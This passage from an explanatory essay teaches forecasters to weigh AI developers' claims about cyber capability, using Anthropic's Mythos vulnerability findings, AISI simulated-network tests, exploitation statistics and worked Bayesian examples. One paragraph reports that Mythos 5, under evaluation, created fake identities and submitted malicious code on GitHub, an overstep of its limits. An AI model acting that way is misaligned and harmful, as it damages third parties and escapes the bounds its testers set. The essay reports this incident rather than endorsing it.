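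Even so, the claim of "thousands" of serious flaws is probably still true. By May, Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 flaws in open-source software as high or critical. If maintainers upheld about 56% of those ratings, about 3,500 would remain, before removing false alarms. That total excludes the more than ten thousand serious flaws that Anthropic's partners reported in their own software.

Anthropic was slower to publish evidence than it had promised. In July, Garrity of the security data company VulnCheck reported that more than 150 findings had passed the deadline in Anthropic's disclosure policy without an update to Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic added a large batch of findings about a month later. The ledger then listed 202 flaws as fixed and 245 as withdrawn, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 as fixed. Poor record-keeping could explain the difference, but a forecaster should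 prefer the ledger because outsiders can inspect its individual entries.

### Was it unique?

AISLE, which sells a competing system for finding software flaws, reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models could recover much of the analysis behind Anthropic's showcase discoveries. All eight models it tried detected the main flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system, and one cost only $0.11 per million tokens (pieces of text). Sceptics widely cited this result. Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

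However, according to the Effective Altruism Forum essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, AISLE told its models which code to examine, what kind of flaw to look for and what to bear in mind. This tested whether the models could recognise a flaw when pointed to the relevant code, whereas Mythos had to find that code first.

*Needles and haystacks*, by the security company Semgrep, describes a harder test. Semgrep gave five models the whole file containing a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, and asked them to find the vulnerability. None gave a completely correct answer in eight attempts. The closest, Qwen 3.6-plus, pointed to the right function every time but made it the main finding only once. The test was still easier than Anthropic's original search, because Semgrep told the models which file to read. The two experiments suggest that smaller models could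 understand the flaws but would have struggled to find them unaided.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a large rival released in the same month as Mythos Preview, scored 71.4% on AISI's expert tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Many readers took this as proof that Anthropic had exaggerated, but Epoch explains that early comparisons often used an older version of Mythos Preview than the one Anthropic gave its partners. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three. On Epoch's index, GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend, with an interval of one to five months that overlaps Mythos Preview's.

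In April, Mythos Preview was probably the best model at writing exploits, with a lead that lasted months. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no route planted for the attacker. Both OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, broke in on every completed run. This is the best outside support so far for OpenAI's claim about Astra, although results on one simulated network can't establish that it would succeed against "many" real ones.

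AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July that models anyone can download trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that a Chinese model, downloadable since November, matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks. When a developer claims that no other model has some cyber ability, a forecaster should expect the claim to stop being true within about half a year.

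### Did harm follow?

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) traced 126 flaws to Anthropic's project. Attackers had exploited one of them by the end of June. They had exploited 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 flaws that people had found with help from any AI, about the same share as for flaws in general. Garrity concluded that the danger had been "overhyped relative to the evidence available today".

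These figures are a poor test of Anthropic's warning. Defenders found the 126 flaws and reported them for fixing. Anthropic had warned about flaws that attackers might find with a similar model, and attackers wouldn't register those in a public database or credit the AI. The total number of flaws known to be under attack is more relevant. VulnCheck added 495 to its list in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of published flaws grew by 45%. Attackers did get faster, with the median time from publication to known exploitation falling from 120 days to 80. This looks like a modest worsening, far short of the severe fallout that Anthropic had described as possible.

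Some of the clearest incidents of 2026, including the intrusion at Hugging Face, came from models under test. During an AISI evaluation in July, Mythos 5 created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that Anthropic called this behaviour severe. Anthropic's April warning had concentrated on attackers who get hold of such a model, so a forecaster who relied on it would have put too little weight on accidents during testing.

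### Reassurances that did not last

In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control systems. In May, a newer version completed it in three of ten attempts. According to Epoch, Anthropic had been offering its partners this stronger version since 7 April, so the April result was already out of date for the model they were using. That result was also weak reassurance from the start because, as AISI explained, the older version got stuck in the ordinary computing parts of the network and never really faced the industrial ones.

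In November, Anthropic also reversed its April judgement on automated research. It based the reversal on future models, so the earlier judgement may have been right about Mythos Preview. But a forecaster who had read "below the threshold" as "safely below" would have been surprised by the reversal.

### Why a quiet year proves little

People who heed a warning can prevent the harm it predicts. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, and its partners fixed flaws before attackers could use them. If few attacks followed, that might be because the danger was never great or because the precautions worked.

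Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is as dangerous as its developer claims. If it is, the chance of a severe attack within six months is 60% after a wide release and 10% after a restricted one. If it isn't, the chance is 5% either way. Six months without a severe attack after a wide release would lower the forecaster's estimate that the claim is true from 50% to about 30%. After a restricted release, they would lower it only to about 49%. These figures are invented, but whenever precautions work well, a lack of harm gives the forecaster almost no information about how dangerous the model would have been without them.

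Cases where nobody took the precaution are better evidence. GPT-5.5 is a partial example. OpenAI released it more widely and no catastrophe followed, but it had safeguards and was weaker at writing exploits. The downloadable Kimi model is a better example, because users can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall it. A forecaster could ask, "Will VulnCheck add more than 750 exploited flaws to its list in the first half of 2027?" That would be about 50% more than in the first half of 2026. A "yes" might have other causes, and a "no" might mean defenders had used the intervening months well, but either answer would be more informative than the calm of summer 2026.

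Vague wording such as "could be severe" makes scoring even harder, and outcomes arrive late. The median time between a flaw's publication and known exploitation is 80 days, so many of the flaws published in June could not have appeared in Garrity's half-year figures.

The sample is also tiny. Five of the eight claims in the scorecard concern one model, and a forecaster should treat those five as little more than one or two independent cases. Even if a developer had made four independent claims and three were true, its underlying rate of true claims could plausibly be from about 34% to 92%, assuming the forecaster began by considering every rate equally likely.

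### What the record shows about each developer

Anthropic's claims about what its models can do have mostly held up when outsiders tested them. Its counts and ratings have been less reliable. Others found errors in figures such as requests per second and the severity of flaws, and these errors mostly made the danger look larger. A forecaster can reasonably accept Anthropic's next claim of a jump in cyber skill before outsiders test it, but should cut any unreviewed count of serious flaws by about 40%.

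OpenAI overestimated the danger of GPT-2 and seems to have been right about Astra's ability. Its worst errors were in its first accounts of its own incidents, which understated the trouble. The GPT-2 case should get very little weight in this assessment, because most of the people who made the decision about that model have left and the company now follows a written framework.

Google DeepMind isn't in the scorecard because it has made no comparably famous claim, and forecasters should not count that for or against its honesty. The record contains almost nothing on biological weapons, because outsiders can't safely publish the tests that would settle a claim. The record also can't show whether Anthropic inflated its severity ratings on purpose, since the model produced those ratings and may just be bad at rating severity.

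## Combining the evidence into a probability

A forecaster who knows how a developer's past claims turned out still has to combine that record with the new claim, any leaks and whatever the developer did about the danger. Bayes' rule is the formula for combining them, but the forecaster has to estimate the probabilities that go into it.

### One case from start to finish

In this invented case, a developer launches a model and a forecaster asks, "Will a government testing institute report, within six months of the launch, that this model completed a simulated cyberattack that no earlier model had completed?" One full completion counts, however many attempts it took and even if the testers had switched off the model's safeguards. Both rules follow AISI's practice in testing Mythos Preview and Astra.

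The forecaster starts with a prior of 30%. Like every other number in the case, this is an assumption, but it is reasonable given the real record. Models completed AISI's simulated networks for the first time in April, May and December 2026. Most new models, though, don't complete a network that no earlier model had completed. GPT-5.5 completed one that Mythos Preview had already completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the hardest network, Zero Energy.

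The trend in cyber capabilities is a reason not to go much below 30%. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Over six months, task length would multiply by 1.7 at the slower rate and by 2.4 at the faster one.

The forecaster should also check that the institute still has an exercise no model has solved. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy. AISI's chief executive had expected it to last much longer. If a model beats the last unsolved exercise just before the launch, six months may barely be enough to build another, test the model on it and publish the result.

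The table gives the whole calculation. "Yes" and "no" are the answers to the forecaster's question.

| Evidence (all numbers assumed) | Chance of seeing it if yes | Chance if no | Likelihood ratio | New odds | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | | | | 0.43 | 30% |
| The developer publicly calls the model a serious cyber danger | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.33 | 0.57 | 36% |
| A leaked draft repeats the claim | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.63 | 39% |
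| The developer restricts the release | 0.50 | 0.15 | 3.33 | 2.10 | 68% |
| The same restriction, if a shortage of computing power could explain it | 0.50 | 0.35 | 1.43 | 0.90 | 47% |

The last row replaces the one above it, so both start from the 39% that the forecaster had after reading the draft.

The public claim has little effect on the probability because a developer that sells cyber tools would often make it even if its model were weak. The 0.60 is also high because "no" includes cases where the model is dangerous but the institute tests it too late or never publishes the result.

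The leaked draft of the announcement adds little evidence once the developer has made the claim in public. The same office wrote both texts, so given the public claim, the draft was about as likely to make it just as strongly whether the claim is true or false. The forecaster still gives the draft a little weight, because a claim that appeared early and survived editing is a little less likely to be a last-minute embellishment.

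The restriction moves the forecast most because it is a potentially costly signal. That signal would be weaker if the developer were short of computing power. *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reports that sceptics suspected such a shortage was behind Anthropic's limited release of Mythos. Anthropic said it limited the release purely for safety, but the suspicion grew as people across the industry talked about the company's reliability problems.

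In the invented case, the possible shortage lowers the forecast by 21 points, more than the claim and the draft together had raised it. A forecaster who thinks there is an even chance of a shortage can average 0.15 and 0.35 to get 0.25, which makes the ratio 2 and the forecast 56%.

This may still be too simple, because a shortage would also make a developer more likely to restrict a model that really was dangerous. If that raised the chance under "yes" from 0.50 to 0.65, the ratio in the last row would be 1.9 and the forecast would be 54% instead of 47%.

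### Counting one statement twice

A forecaster who treated the draft as independent of the announcement would give it the same ratio of 1.33, and the forecast after the draft would be 43% instead of 39%. That error is small, but three news articles about the announcement usually follow. If the forecaster also counts each article as an independent warning, the forecast reaches 64% before the forecaster considers the restriction, even though all five texts repeat one developer's claim.

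People make this mistake even when they know exactly where their information came from. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) paid people to guess the number of items in an imaginary container. One group saw unbiased estimates from four computers. The other saw the first computer's estimate and the average of that estimate with each of the other three. The second group could work out the same four estimates, but every number they saw included the first one.

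In one round, the first computer's estimate was 2,543 and the others were 10,780, 6,898 and 8,708. The best guess was the average of the four, about 7,230, and the median guess in the first group matched it. The median in the second group was 6,200, because many people gave the repeated low number too much weight. Over the experiment, the second group earned about €2.70 less per person than the first, almost half of what people typically earned for accuracy, and the error persisted even when the stakes were tripled.

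Drawing attention to the overlap did help. When people saw both versions of the problem, the vast majority got it right. The error also almost disappeared when there were only two computers and one average. Forecasters can do something similar by drawing an arrow from each document to the source of its information. If all the arrows lead back to one test result, the documents count as one piece of evidence.

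Estimating how much two related sources overlap is harder. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021) uses the example of financial consultants who base their advice on the same data, and shows that a common origin doesn't rule out any pattern of correlation. So a forecaster can't conclude that the draft's ratio is 1.10 just because one office wrote both texts. A cautious forecaster could try every ratio from 1, for a pure copy, to 1.33, for a fully independent claim, which gives probabilities from 36% to 43%.

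Asking an AI model for a second opinion can lead to the same error. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a decision-maker who treats her own information and an AI's as independent when they overlap, and so mistakes agreement for corroboration. If the forecaster and the AI have both read the launch page, their agreement adds little evidence beyond what the page already provided.

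### Treating "leaked" as "true"

A forecaster impressed by the secrecy of the draft might think it nine times as likely to appear if the answer is yes as if it is no, which would raise the forecast from 36% to 84%. A ratio of 9 might suit a tester's log showing that the model had completed a similar exercise, but the leaked text is an unpublished advertisement.

A forecast of 84% could be too high even if everything in the draft were true. If there is a one in five chance that the institute won't test the model and report in time, the forecast can't reasonably exceed 80%, however skilled the model is. Working out this ceiling first helps because people reading about a frightening ability easily forget that the question also depends on the government institute's timetable.

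### Discounting a claim below zero

The opposite mistake is to become less worried after hearing a self-interested warning. Lowering the forecast from 30% to 20% requires a likelihood ratio of 0.58. The developer would have to make the claim, for example, 35% of the time when the answer is yes and 60% of the time when it is no, which is implausible for a company that wants to look powerful. A motive to exaggerate brings the ratio closer to 1, where the forecast stays at 30%, but doesn't by itself bring it below 1.

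A claim can justify lowering a forecast if the speaker would have made a stronger claim had the facts allowed it. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, tested this with a game about five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long. A contestant could see all five sticks and show one to a judge, and earned a reward if the judge decided that the sticks' average length was above five inches. Other contestants had the opposite goal.

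If a contestant who wants five sticks to seem long shows one of only six inches, it is probably the longest. If it is, and all lengths were equally likely to begin with, the five sticks average about four inches. So although six inches is above the midpoint of the possible lengths, the contestant's choice to show that stick is evidence that the average is below the midpoint.

Of the 723 people who completed the experiment, about two-thirds expected contestants to show their strongest stick first. When these people saw weak evidence, their average belief in the contestant's case fell to 34.7, on a scale where 50 meant no change. The average among the other participants stayed at 50.1.

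Both groups reasoned sensibly from what they expected of the speaker, so forecasters should ask what a developer would normally show. If a developer that usually boasts of completed exercises now mentions only "meaningful advances", it might use those words 20% of the time when the answer is yes and 35% of the time when it is no. The forecast would then fall from 30% to 20%, which is also the cynic's figure, but here the developer's usual behavior justifies it.

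### Noticing what never came

The developer in the invented case had published an outside tester's results with each of its last three launches, but published none this time. The forecaster had put the chance of seeing such results at 70% if the answer was yes and 40% if it was no. The chances of seeing none were therefore 30% and 60%, a ratio of one half, which lowers the forecast from 47% to 31%, almost back to the prior. A forecaster who considered only published documents would have stayed at 47%.

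Enke (2017), in *What You See Is All There Is*, studied why people overlook missing evidence. A computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants estimated their average. Each participant got one number and then saw some of the other five, mostly those on the same side of 100 as their own. They knew this rule, so they could infer roughly what the hidden numbers were.

In one round, a person whose own number was 130 also saw 130, 150 and 110. The average of these four is 130. But two numbers were missing, and each must have been 50, 70 or 90, so a sensible guess for each was 70. Including those two guesses lowers the estimate to 110, and the true answer was 106.

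Some people corrected fully for the missing numbers, but many others answered exactly as if the hidden numbers didn't exist. A large majority could estimate a hidden number when Enke asked about it directly, so the errors mostly didn't come from bad arithmetic. A prompt to think about the players they couldn't see was enough to correct most people. But when Enke showed people the answers of others with the same information, hardly anyone changed their answer, even when it was wrong.

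So forecasters can't count on a disagreement with colleagues to reveal a missing test, and they need a list of what they expected to see. The experiment was easier than real forecasting in one respect, because people knew the rule that hid the numbers. Developers seldom publish their rules for choosing which results to release, so the estimates of 0.70 and 0.40 could easily be wrong. Forecasters can improve them by checking how regularly the developer included such results before and whether the tester had time to finish.

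### Setting the ratios before the launch

Forecasters should set their likelihood ratios before they read the announcement, because afterwards almost any wording can seem like what a developer with a dangerous model would write. They can list what the developer might say and do if the answer were yes, and if it were no, and assign a probability to each item.

The developer's record helps a forecaster estimate the probability. Of three models, OpenAI rated the two that completed Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, Critical for cyber capability, and rated the one that failed, GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

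Taken literally, this record gives the Critical rating an infinite likelihood ratio, which three models are too few to support. Forecasters commonly correct for this by adding one imaginary Critical model and one imaginary non-Critical model to each group. OpenAI's rating would then be Critical for three out of four models that complete the exercise and one out of three that don't, so the ratio is 3/4 divided by 1/3, or 2.25. The two Astra models are close relatives, and counting them as one case lowers the ratio to 2. That is a reasonable starting point for OpenAI's next Critical rating, but it doesn't cover the company's vaguer warnings.

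A single number for each ratio hides how little the forecaster knows. A better format comes from research on eliciting expert judgements. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people 14 questions about future events on the Great Barrier Reef, such as what the density of a destructive starfish would be. For each question, people gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. They answered privately, saw and discussed one another's answers, then answered privately again.

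Pooled answers almost always beat individual ones, and the second round improved both. Part of the benefit came from discovering that people had understood the same question differently. But these methods may help less with likelihood ratios, because the study concerned quantities that were later measured, and nobody can measure how often a developer would have issued a warning about a harmless model.

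*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to AI risk, estimating how models' benchmark scores affect each stage of an attack. For one scenario, a ransomware attack on smaller companies, each expert had to give 50 estimates, with a range and reasons for each. The whole process takes weeks or months, so a forecaster with only an afternoon should reserve this level of detail for the estimate that matters most.

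In the invented case, uncertainty about the restriction affects the forecast more than uncertainty about the public claim. If the chance of the public claim when the answer is "no" could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.70, the forecast after that step runs from 41% to 33%. If the chance of a restriction when the answer is "no" could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.45, the final forecast runs from 68% to 41%. An hour spent looking for waiting lists, outages and price changes is therefore more useful than an hour spent on the wording of the announcement.

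It also helps to ask other people, and *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* describes consulting a diverse group as usual best practice. Each person should write down a probability before hearing anyone else's. Three people who have read the same leaked draft will still share any mistakes it led them into, so at least one should start from the test results.

### A checklist

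1. Write a question with a deadline, a named source for the answer and a rule for borderline results.
2. Set the prior from earlier models before reading any launch material.
3. Estimate the chance that nobody tests the model or publishes in time. This puts a ceiling on the forecast.
4. List what the developer would say and do if the answer were yes, and if it were no. Put a chance on each item.
5. Include things you expect to see, such as a customary test result, so that you notice if they don't appear.
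6. For every document, find out who wrote it, for whom, and how it got out.
7. Trace each claim to its origin. Give a repeated claim extra weight only for what the new source adds.
8. For every costly-looking action, look for a commercial reason that would make it cheap.
9. If the developer gains from being believed, move the ratio towards 1. Go below 1 only if a harmless model would make the statement more likely.
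10. Give each ratio a low, a high and a best value. Research the one that changes the answer most.
11. Multiply the prior odds by the ratios, convert the result to a probability and check it against the ceiling.
12. Get private estimates from other people, discuss the differences and revise once.
13. Record the prior, the final forecast, the reasons and the date on which to check the answer.

### Keeping score

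The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures how far a forecast was from what happened. The outcome counts as 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no, and the score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. Lower is better. If the forecaster in the invented case said 47% and the institute then reported a first completion, the score would be

(0.47 − 1)² = 0.28.

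If no such report appeared, the score would be 0.22. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so a higher average over many questions is a bad sign.

Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes 47% and reports it expects a score of about 0.25. Reporting 68% to sound decisive worsens the expected score to about 0.29. The bolder forecast may still win by luck on a single question, so a useful comparison needs at least a few dozen questions, preferably about several developers, because ten questions about one model may all depend on the same fact.

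For each question, the prior is worth scoring as well as the final forecast. In the invented case, the prior of 30% would score 0.49 after a yes and 0.09 after a no. If the priors score better on average than the final forecasts over many questions, the forecaster has been giving the developers' words and actions too much weight, or updating on them in the wrong direction, and should move the ratios closer to 1.
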